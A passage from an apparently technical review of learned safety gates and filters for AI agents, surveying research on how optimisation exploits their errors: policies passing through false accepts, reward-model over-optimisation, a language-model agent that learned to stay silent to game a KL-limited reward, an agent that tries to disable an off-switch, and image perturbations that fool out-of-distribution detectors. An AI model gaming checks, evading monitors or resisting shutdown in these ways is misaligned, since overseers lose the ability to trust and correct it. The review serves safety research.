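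Oh and colleagues tested a checked gate and a purely learned one on a simulated two-wheeled car. The car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled square in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside the walls in the other. The checked gate simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come safely to a near stop. The purely learned gate relied on a value function. They compared the gates with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and one designed to keep the average number of violations within a set limit.

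Over five random seeds, the checked gate had no violations on either task. The purely learned gate had some, but fewer than either baseline. Policies trained with the gates earned at least as much reward as the baselines. Cumulative violations also levelled off during training. Oh and colleagues explain this by noting that even the ordinary algorithm learned to avoid violations as it converged.

These results show that an imperfect gate can be useful during training, but they are a mild test of whether a policy will exploit one. An episode ended as soon as the car crossed a wall or hit a pillar, so the policy lost all later reward whenever a false accept led to a crash. In the robot example, this would be like the robot earning less reward on the railway than on the footpath.

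### How search finds rare errors

A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the gate can find false accepts without any training. If one in 1,000 passing candidates is a false accept, the chance that $N$ independent passing candidates include at least one is $1 - 0.999^N$, or about 63% for 1,000 candidates.

Whether the planner chooses the false accept depends on how that action's predicted reward compares with the other candidates'. If predicted reward is unrelated to safety, the chosen action is unsafe 0.1% of the time, however many candidates there are. If false accepts always have the highest predicted reward, the planner chooses one whenever one is present. The last column of the table shows a case in between, where predicted rewards are normally distributed with the same spread for both groups, but the average is two standard deviations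 higher for false accepts than for safe actions.

| Candidates that pass the gate | At least one is a false accept | Planner chooses a false accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

The gate and the policy are the same in every row, so a false-accept rate measured with 10 candidates does little to predict the rate for a planner that uses thousands, as Kang and colleagues' planner did. Candidates that are similar to one another will cover fewer distinct errors than independent ones.

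Proposing actions until the gate accepts one is also a form of search. Suppose that in a difficult state the gate blocks 98% of the policy's proposals, accepts 1% that are safe, and accepts 1% that are unsafe. The chance of an unsafe action is then 1% with one attempt and about 43% with up to 100 attempts, the limit in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. Since wrong programs sometimes pass, more attempts cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit. The best number of attempts was often below 10. Beyond the best number, the harm from wrong programs outweighed the benefit of more correct ones. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual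 marking of mathematical solutions. The gap between them persisted no matter how many solutions the models sampled, and false positives were more common on harder problems.

### Other channels of optimisation

Gradient-based search can find errors more efficiently than random search. If the gate's score is differentiable, its gradient shows which small change to an action would raise the score most. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses gradients to reduce how much the filter has to intervene. It penalises the policy when its proposals differ from the filtered actions, and passes the gradients back through the filter. But interventions also become rarer if proposals move into regions where the filter wrongly accepts them, and this can't be told apart from a real improvement in the proposals using the gradients alone.

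Reinforcement learning under a gate doesn't require access to the gate's score, because the policy only has to try actions and learn from the rewards that follow. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) relies on this, training robot policies under the same learned filter they will have in deployment so that they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. A policy can avoid an override by proposing a safe action, but also by proposing an unsafe one that the filter misses.

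The choice of algorithm affects what the policy learns from being blocked. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some common algorithms ignore changes made to their actions, while others learn to avoid changes that reduce reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), an agent trained with one version of SARSA, which learns from the modified action, tries to disable an off-switch. Developers can therefore reduce the incentive to disable a gate by choosing a suitable algorithm, but this does not remove the reward for a false accept, because the gate leaves that action unmodified.

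Developers can also exploit a gate's errors by accident when they choose among finished policies. Suppose they train 20 policies, each with a 5% chance of learning to use a false accept that raises its reward. The chance that at least one policy learns this is about 64%. If the developers deploy the policy with the highest reward, they will probably choose one that uses a false accept, even though each training run was unlikely to produce one. Counting actual failures as well as reward would help if the test is long enough for failures to appear.

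### When the policy and the gate share errors

A false accept is most dangerous when the policy also overestimates the action's reward. Suppose a robot's training data contain no glass doors. The policy's world model may predict that the robot can take a shortcut through one, and a gate trained on the same data may predict no obstacle.

If the policy wrongly favours 5% of unsafe actions and the gate wrongly allows 5% of all unsafe actions, both errors occur for 0.25% of unsafe actions when the errors are independent. When the errors coincide completely, both occur for 5%, which is 20 times as many, although the gate's average error rate is the same.

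Training the gate on separate data reduces the errors it shares with the agent only if those data cover what the agent's data missed. A simulator that exaggerates tyre grip would lead both to classify fast cornering as safe, even if they were trained on different simulated runs. The critic and the world model in Cao and Bansal's slippery-car experiment shared an error of this kind.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

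Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control. A gate relies on such a relationship, the correlation between its score and safety in the test data. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the basic case as a gate, in which a regulator that can't measure a goal $G$ permits every state where a proxy $M$ is at least $c$. The paper distinguishes four ways the proxy can fail, and these often occur together.

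In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true quantity plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. If true safety is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is normally distributed with variance 0.25, an action with a score of 2 has an expected safety of 1.6. A stricter threshold still selects safer actions, but on average they are less safe than their scores suggest.

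In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the agent into a region where the learned relationship no longer holds. A critic trained on slow walking may judge a robot's stability well using the angle of its body. At a higher speed, the robot may fall at an angle that was safe when it walked slowly.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the score without the change in safety that the score normally indicates. If a gate uses a camera on the robot's arm to estimate how far away people are, turning the camera away from them raises the score without making anyone safer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores, which makes the scores useless as a measure of learning.

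In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals chooses its actions based on how the regulator uses the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described its language models as too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that the regressional form stretches the original law. The railway example fits more than one category but does not require an adversary.

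#### Why rare, large errors matter

The harm from over-optimisation depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top candidates falls towards zero very slowly as selection for $M$ becomes stricter, and $G$ keeps improving.

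The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from one huge error than from an unusually good candidate. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, $G$ first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back to the average it has with no selection. Along the way, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top candidates, so further selection lowers $G$.

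El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one should be under such errors. If the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. In a toy simulation of a recommendation system, they drew 100,000 candidate algorithms and scored them with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the algorithm that scored highest on it scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available one scored 56,539.

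A gate's errors may not be independent of the goal, since the largest errors may well concern the most dangerous actions. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), heavy-tailed errors tend to be larger when the goal is lower, and stricter selection on the measure then drives the goal towards its minimum. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving under stricter selection even if the two are correlated.

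These results apply most directly when a system maximises the gate's score. A policy that only has to clear a threshold gains nothing from scoring far above it. But a threshold doesn't remove the incentive when a system searches for actions with higher scores, as TAIL-Safe does. It also doesn't stop a policy from searching for higher task reward among the actions that pass.

Over-optimisation is common but not universal. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on imperfect rewards in various small simulated environments, and in 19.3% of experiments the true reward eventually fell as optimisation pressure increased. They propose a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids this fall. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm without a mathematical description of the gap between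 the objective and the intended goal. Developers of a learned gate rarely have such a description.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

One response is to keep the policy close to a trusted reference policy. Developers often do this by limiting the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The divergence is large when the policy makes an action much more likely than the reference does, and infinite when the policy gives any probability to an action that the reference never takes.

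Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed reward errors can defeat a limit on KL divergence. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one output from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, but if the reward for that output is too high by a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000 with no real benefit. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty can produce arbitrarily good results. They tested two language reward models, which appeared to be light-tailed, but they consider independence unlikely in practice.

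*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a different problem, which arises when the reference policy is a learned imitation. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

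The problem provably persists in novel situations even for an idealised imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to simpler ones. For each hypothesis, there is a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, and then pursues maximum reward. Both fit the data equally well before the event. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant keeps at least about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight. The policy can therefore switch to near-maximum reward after the event while adding at most 20 bits in total to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it then runs. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

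Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for each conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With the smaller budget, the agent moved in the same direction with moderate success. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's original teaching better than the larger-budget agent's in 88.7% of comparisons.

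A density gate that checks one step at a time could fail in the same way. It might flag the first few silent turns, but the later ones would look familiar. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because it does not show that policies with near-maximum reward are generally simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible model of the person, and asks for help with a probability equal to whatever remains. If three such models give probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001 for an action, the imitator uses 0.001. If one of the plausible models is correct, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The exact method requires too much computation. They think an ensemble might approximate it, but are reluctant to rely on one where errors could be catastrophic.

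### When the pressure is weak

Training does little to push a policy towards exploiting a gate if false accepts earn no extra reward, as with Zhang and Cho's driving policy. Developers can also penalise failures, but the penalty has to be large enough. If crossing the railway causes a collision in 1% of attempts, the penalty for a collision must exceed 200 points before the footpath, with its reward of 1, becomes the better choice. The policy also has to experience collisions in training to learn from the penalty, but the gate is meant to prevent those collisions. *RECREG* (2026) includes safety in the update that trains the task policy because its gate may allow unsafe actions early in training.

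Limiting the search by generating fewer candidates, allowing fewer retries or ending training earlier also reduces the pressure on the gate. The agent loses some reward, because the search that finds false accepts also finds better safe actions.

A third option is to train the policy without the gate and add the gate only at deployment. The policy then receives no signal about which unsafe actions the gate lets through. However, Oh and colleagues note that a policy trained without a filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, which makes the agent switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. If developers respond by testing several policies with the gate and keeping the one that performs best, they are again selecting for the gate's errors. Training without the gate also doesn't prevent errors that the gate and the policy share.

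## Experiments in which a policy was optimised under a learned gate

Researchers test whether optimisation defeats a learned gate by training a policy with the gate switched on and measuring failures independently of the gate. Robotics studies usually get this measurement from the simulator, while language model studies more often use a larger model as the judge. The outcome depends on whether the gate keeps learning as the policy changes, and on whether actions the gate wrongly accepts earn extra reward.

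### Offline reinforcement learning

Some of the first tests came from offline reinforcement learning. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained an ordinary algorithm on a million transitions from an expert policy controlling a simulated one-legged hopper. The new policy soon stopped copying the expert because its value network, which predicts the long-term reward of an action, overestimated actions that were missing from the data.

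Fujimoto and colleagues then tried to use ensemble disagreement to keep the policy close to the data. They trained ensembles of 4 and 10 value networks on the expert's records, and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks' predictions had the smallest standard deviation. The networks learned alongside the policy, but only from those records. The policy would have learned to copy the expert if disagreement had been low only for the expert's actions. It did not copy the expert with either ensemble, and it performed worse in the simulator than the method Fujimoto and colleagues propose. The ensembles did stabilise the value estimates, which had diverged under the ordinary algorithm.

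This policy had no task reward that could favour actions other than the expert's. It presumably departed from the expert's actions because the networks also agreed about other actions. The test is harsher than most gates would face, since the policy was trained directly to minimise the score rather than just keep it under a threshold.

The proposed method, BCQ, works more like a density gate. A generative model generates actions similar to the recorded ones, a second network can adjust each one within a set range, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest predicted value. With a small range, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. When Fujimoto and colleagues widened the range, performance on the hopper fell and the value estimates became less stable, because the policy could reach more actions with overestimated values.

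#### Learned penalties and the true error

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared learned uncertainty penalties with the true error of the dynamics model, which the penalties are meant to estimate. They trained an ensemble of dynamics models once, on recorded data, and kept it fixed. They then trained a policy to maximise predicted reward minus a penalty, and measured its actual reward in the simulator. The penalties included the largest amount of noise that any model in the ensemble predicted, the disagreement between the models, and the actual prediction error, which the simulator supplied.

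The third penalty is the true error, so it has no mistakes for a policy to exploit. If policies had been heavily exploiting mistakes in the learned penalties, the true error should have produced much better results. The table shows the average reward in the simulator.

| Penalty | Cheetah running | Walker walking | Cheetah jumping | Ant running at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
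| Predicted noise | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | Not available | 3,819 | Not available |

In the last two tasks, the data showed the animal running straight ahead, but the new reward was for jumping or running at an angle. To do well, the policy had to move in ways the data didn't cover, and the penalties mattered most in these tasks. On the jumping task, a penalty based on the true error did no better than one based on predicted noise, and on the running task it did about 9% better. This is evidence against heavy exploitation of the learned penalty, but it comes from only two tasks, and an average reward can hide rare, serious failures.

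How much leaving out the penalty lowers scores is also uncertain. Without the penalty, the jumping scores varied greatly between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 5,625. MBPO, the earlier method on which MOPO builds, also has no penalty and averaged 2,971.

The penalty did not make the policy reliable when the task required behaviour far from the data. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the ant for running at 60 degrees from its recorded direction, the policy scored 841, while the best recorded run scored 1,954 under the same reward. At 90 degrees, the policy scored −503 and the best recorded run scored 839.

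#### Scores on data from an exploiting policy

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores still track a model's errors after a policy has learned to exploit the model. First they trained dynamics models on one dataset and evaluated them on data from other policies in the same environment. Then they trained policies inside the models with no penalty and selected the policies whose reward the models overestimated most. They replayed these policies' imagined steps in the simulator to find the true error of each prediction.

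The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true error. The correlation is 1 if the score ranks the predictions in exactly the order of their true error, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Uncertainty score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
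| Largest gap between two predictions (used by MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (used by MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The three useful scores lost about 0.2 in HalfCheetah but hardly changed in Hopper. Linear correlations show the same difference. For the ensemble standard deviation, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.52 in HalfCheetah and from 0.56 to 0.55 in Hopper. So exploiting a model can make an uncertainty score less informative, but it doesn't always.

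These policies trained without a penalty, so training did not reward them for finding places where the score was wrongly low. The correlations show what happens when a policy exploits the model that a gate monitors, which is a weaker test than training a policy against the gate itself.

A gate also needs to catch the worst errors, which a good average correlation does not ensure. Lu and colleagues found that large prediction errors tend to come in isolated spikes. When they used each score to detect the largest 1% of errors in the exploiting policies' data, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25. Averaged over thresholds, roughly three in four alarms would be false. This is still far better than the precision of about 1% expected by chance.

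Much of MOPO's early weakness came from its settings. Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the type of penalty, its weight, the number of models and the length of the imagined runs. On 12 standard datasets, this raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2 in the same code. The best settings often combined longer imagined runs with heavier penalties. But better settings can only help where the penalty reflects the model's error. Berger and colleagues' 2026 experiments found that disagreement in a world model can shrink while the error grows.

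### Reward-model ensembles

Researchers have studied optimisation against learned scores most closely in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Unlike a gate, a reward model has no threshold, and the language model gains from raising the score as far as it can, which makes RLHF a hard test for a learned score.

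*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced a cheap way to run such tests. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaces human labellers and labels 100,000 pairs of responses, which are used to train smaller proxy models. The policy is then trained to raise its score from a fixed proxy, and the gold model's score is treated as the true one. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, although the proxy's score had improved. This pattern is called over-optimisation.

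One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the system picks the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then closely followed

$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),
$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a small one, at least for the two sizes tested.

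#### Five models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used this set-up to test fixed ensembles of five proxies. All five started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data, differing only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

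They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \ldots, R_5$. The first is the mean, $\bar R$. The second is the lowest score, which exceeds a threshold only if every member's score does, so it resembles five gates in a row. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$
R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar R - \lambda\, \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2 .
$$

The best-of-$n$ experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement led to no over-optimisation. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the mean. For a 44-million-parameter proxy, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

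Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to prevent over-optimisation, and performance fell significantly.

This experiment is limited because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, the proxies will learn to do the same, and longer answers will register as an improvement.

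#### What every member gets wrong

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. If the reward is uncertain and the policy pays a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the cautious reward is

$$
\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],
$$

where the average is over the possible rewards, such as the scores of the ensemble's members. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the over-optimisation curve.) When $\beta$ is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when it is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the disagreement penalty.

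The table applies these rules to two made-up sets of scores for a bad response, with $\beta = 1$.

| Scores from five models | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Full formula | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −1 | −1.42 | −3 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If one member gives a bad response a low score, the cautious rules sharply lower that response's combined score, but no rule can correct a mistake that all five members share. Training may also push the policy towards responses that all five score too highly.

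Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this with human preference data instead of a gold model. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times, making 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles drawn from all five pretraining runs with ensembles drawn from a single run.

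The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half of the time. As reinforcement learning changed the policy, the reward models' rankings of its responses agreed less and less. The response that one model scored highest got higher scores from models with the same pretraining run than from models with different ones, which suggests that models from the same run shared errors from pretraining.

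The scores needed a correction before they could be combined. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores does not affect training. If one member scores every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others do, it will usually supply the lowest score, whether or not it has detected a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this arbitrary constant by adding a training term that pulls the scores for each pair of responses towards a total of zero.

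They optimised policies against fixed ensembles of five reward models, using both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Because that model might share the ensembles' errors, they also used a separate language model, PaLM 2 Large, which had not seen the preference data, as a second judge. Ensembles did better than single models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation, though it had done well in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

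Even the most varied ensembles had errors shared by all their members, and training amplified those errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality made them too long. Policies trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every member of an insufficiently varied ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. The five models had learned from the same preference data, so changing the pretraining seed could not remove a misleading pattern in those data.

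#### Later variations

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need or to add other signs of uncertainty. A survey in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network but have separate output layers. It reports that adding small trainable components throughout the network protects better against over-optimisation than separate output layers alone. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that members need to differ in more than their last stage of training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty into the policy's training, and its method can estimate that uncertainty by prompting a language model instead of training an ensemble.

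Two other methods penalise unfamiliar responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a measure like the Mahalanobis distance to compare a response's internal features with those of responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for atypical responses in best-of-$n$ sampling. These penalties could catch a strange response that every member of an ensemble overrates. They seem less suited to catching errors such as a preference for slightly longer summaries, since each summary may look ordinary.

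Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*Pessimism's Paradox*, 2026) report that keeping a policy close to its starting point can worsen over-optimisation. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with different degrees of caution, then optimised each against the mean of three fixed reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their index of over-optimisation was 31 for the least cautious version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious.

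This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The three versions also began online training with almost equally varied responses, which counts against the proposed explanation that caution makes responses less varied. The index counts only the moments when the normalised reward score was above normalised accuracy, and the score was below accuracy most of the time.

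*Steering RL Training* tested language models trained against a monitor instead of a reward ensemble. A monitor with access to the right answers reduced cheating without lowering performance, but this does not show how well a monitor that makes mistakes would work.

### Training through a safety filter

Robotics provides the clearest contrary evidence, because some policies trained through a learned filter have remained safe. *FAITH*, from October 2026, trains a reachability critic $Q$, with positive values for actions after which the robot cannot avoid a violation. A second network, the filter, receives the policy's proposed action $a_{\text{nom}}$ and outputs the action $a$ that the robot carries out. It trains to minimise

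$$
\lVert a - a_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\{\,Q(s,a) + \delta,\; 0\,\},
$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term favours small corrections, and the second penalises actions that the critic rates as unsafe. The weight $\lambda$ rises during training to a maximum. The policy itself trains only on the task reward.

In the main experiments, the critic and filter kept learning as the policy changed. In a separate test, the researchers froze a finished filter and trained a policy through it, using two simulated systems. In the simpler system, the policy controls the acceleration of an object on a line. The object is safe between positions −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so a false accept that let the object cross the boundary would clearly increase the policy's reward.

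The table shows the total reward and how often the object stayed safe when it started in a state from which staying safe was possible. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller | 100% | −219.4 |
| Learned filter, updated with the policy | 100% | −220.6 |
| Learned filter, fixed | 99.98% | −221.1 |
| Learned filter with a quarter of the maximum $\lambda$, updated with the policy | 0.01% | −208.2 |
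| Hand-designed filter, strict setting | 99.95% | −241.4 |
| Hand-designed filter, loose setting | 0% | −187.5 |

The policy could have earned more reward by getting past the fixed filter, but it almost never got past, and it still earned nearly as much as the best safe controller. This shows that a policy optimised under a learned gate does not always learn to get past it.

The last row shows what can happen with a worse gate. The hand-designed filter ignores the limit on acceleration, so on its loose setting it can let the object approach the boundary too fast to stop. A policy trained through this filter was unsafe in every run and had the highest reward in the table. The learned filter with a smaller penalty failed almost as often. The paper does not report how often these filters fail with a policy that was not trained through them, so the results do not isolate the effect of training.

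The fixed learned filter also had several advantages. The system's state consists of just two numbers, so the filter's training could cover the important situations thoroughly. That training included randomly chosen proposals as well as the policy's own. The filter had also learned alongside an earlier policy that sought the same reward, so training could correct the errors that the earlier policy found. For each method, the researchers then kept the safest of three late versions of the policy, judged by actual failures on separate test runs.

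The second system was a simulated car that earns reward by driving in a circle. With the fixed filter, every run was safe and the average reward was 18.5, compared with 19.2 when the filter kept learning. Reducing the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter lowered the share of safe runs to 95.3%, but the reward was only 19.0. Violations brought no visible benefit, so the car is a weaker test of whether a policy will seek out a filter's errors.

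In both systems, training the policy without the filter's effects made it less safe. The share of safe runs fell to 97.5% for the object on a line and 98.4% for the car, and both earned less reward. The researchers suggest that a policy that has not adapted to the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which make it harder to train a good filter.

*FAITH* also tested a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering a protected area. With its filter, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% for a policy without a filter, and kept 97% of the reward. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, it stayed out in 85.5% of runs, though some of the entries may have been unavoidable. The filter learned alongside the policy, so these results do not show whether a fixed filter would work in such a complicated system.

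#### Robots that compete through a fixed filter

*Turning Safety into Competence*, from September 2026, used a fixed filter in a more demanding setting. Two simulated four-legged robots face each other on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the competing policies through this filter for 5,000 rounds and kept it in place for the final games. The simulator recorded every violation.

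"Minimally exploitable" in the title refers to exploitation by opponents in the game, not to errors in the filter. The experiments also show how training through a filter affects safety, because the researchers added the same filter to four kinds of policy trained without it.

| Policy | Safe games, equal roles | Games won, equal roles | Safe games, attack and defence | Games won, attack and defence |
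|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through the filter | 90.0% | 76.5% | 87.9% | 77.5% |
| Filter added afterwards (range for four methods) | 84–92% | 41–54% | 69–77% | 31–50% |

The policies in the first row, which trained with the filter, were about as safe as the best of the others in the game with equal roles, and safer than all of them when one robot attacked and the other defended. They also won far more often. Their safety suggests that training did not teach them to exploit the filter's errors, because doing so would probably have caused more violations. The researchers say that the policies learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that it would not override. Policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept interrupting them.

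A physical robot played ten rounds as the attacker and ten as the defender against a person. It avoided violations in eight of the attacking rounds and nine of the defending rounds, and achieved its goal in seven rounds in each role. The person used strategies that the robot had not encountered in training.

The rules of this game gave the policies no reason to exploit a false accept. A robot that got past its filter and then fell over lost at once, so training discouraged the unsafe actions the filter missed as well as those it blocked. Each run in Oh and colleagues' experiments similarly ended at the first crash. Violations still occurred in about one game in ten, so the filter was far from perfect. A game in which a robot could score by colliding with its opponent and then play on would show how many more of the filter's errors the policies could find.

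## Deliberate attacks on out-of-distribution detectors

An outside attacker deliberately looks for a gate's errors, whereas a policy trained under the gate comes across them while pursuing reward. The attacker usually changes the gate's input rather than the agent's actions. In the most common test, the attacker alters an image so that an OOD detector's score crosses the threshold, with a bound that keeps the change small enough that a person would still see the same thing. Researchers often write this bound as a fraction of 255 because digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a bound of 1/255, no value may change by more than one step.

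| | Attacker who alters the input | Policy trained under a gate |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The sensor reading, while the real situation stays the same | The action, and through it the later situations |
| Limit on the change | Usually a small bound | Whatever the agent is able to do |
| Information used | Usually full knowledge of the detector | Often only the reward that follows each action |
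| Reason for a false accept | The attacker wants one | The action earns more reward |

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks on a system that reads traffic signs. The first alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier reads it as a stop sign. The second alters a picture of a stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car doesn't respond to the sign. This is a false block, which is also dangerous if the fallback is unsafe.

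### Why small changes have large effects

A detector can cope well with random noise but fail under an attack that changes each pixel value by the same amount as the noise. Suppose the detector's score responds equally strongly to each of $d$ pixel values, rising with some and falling with others. Random noise raises the score through some values and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels out. An attacker who knows the detector can choose the changes so that they all move the score in the same direction. The effect is then about $\sqrt{d}$ times that of random noise, or about 55 times for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 665 times for one of 384 by 384.

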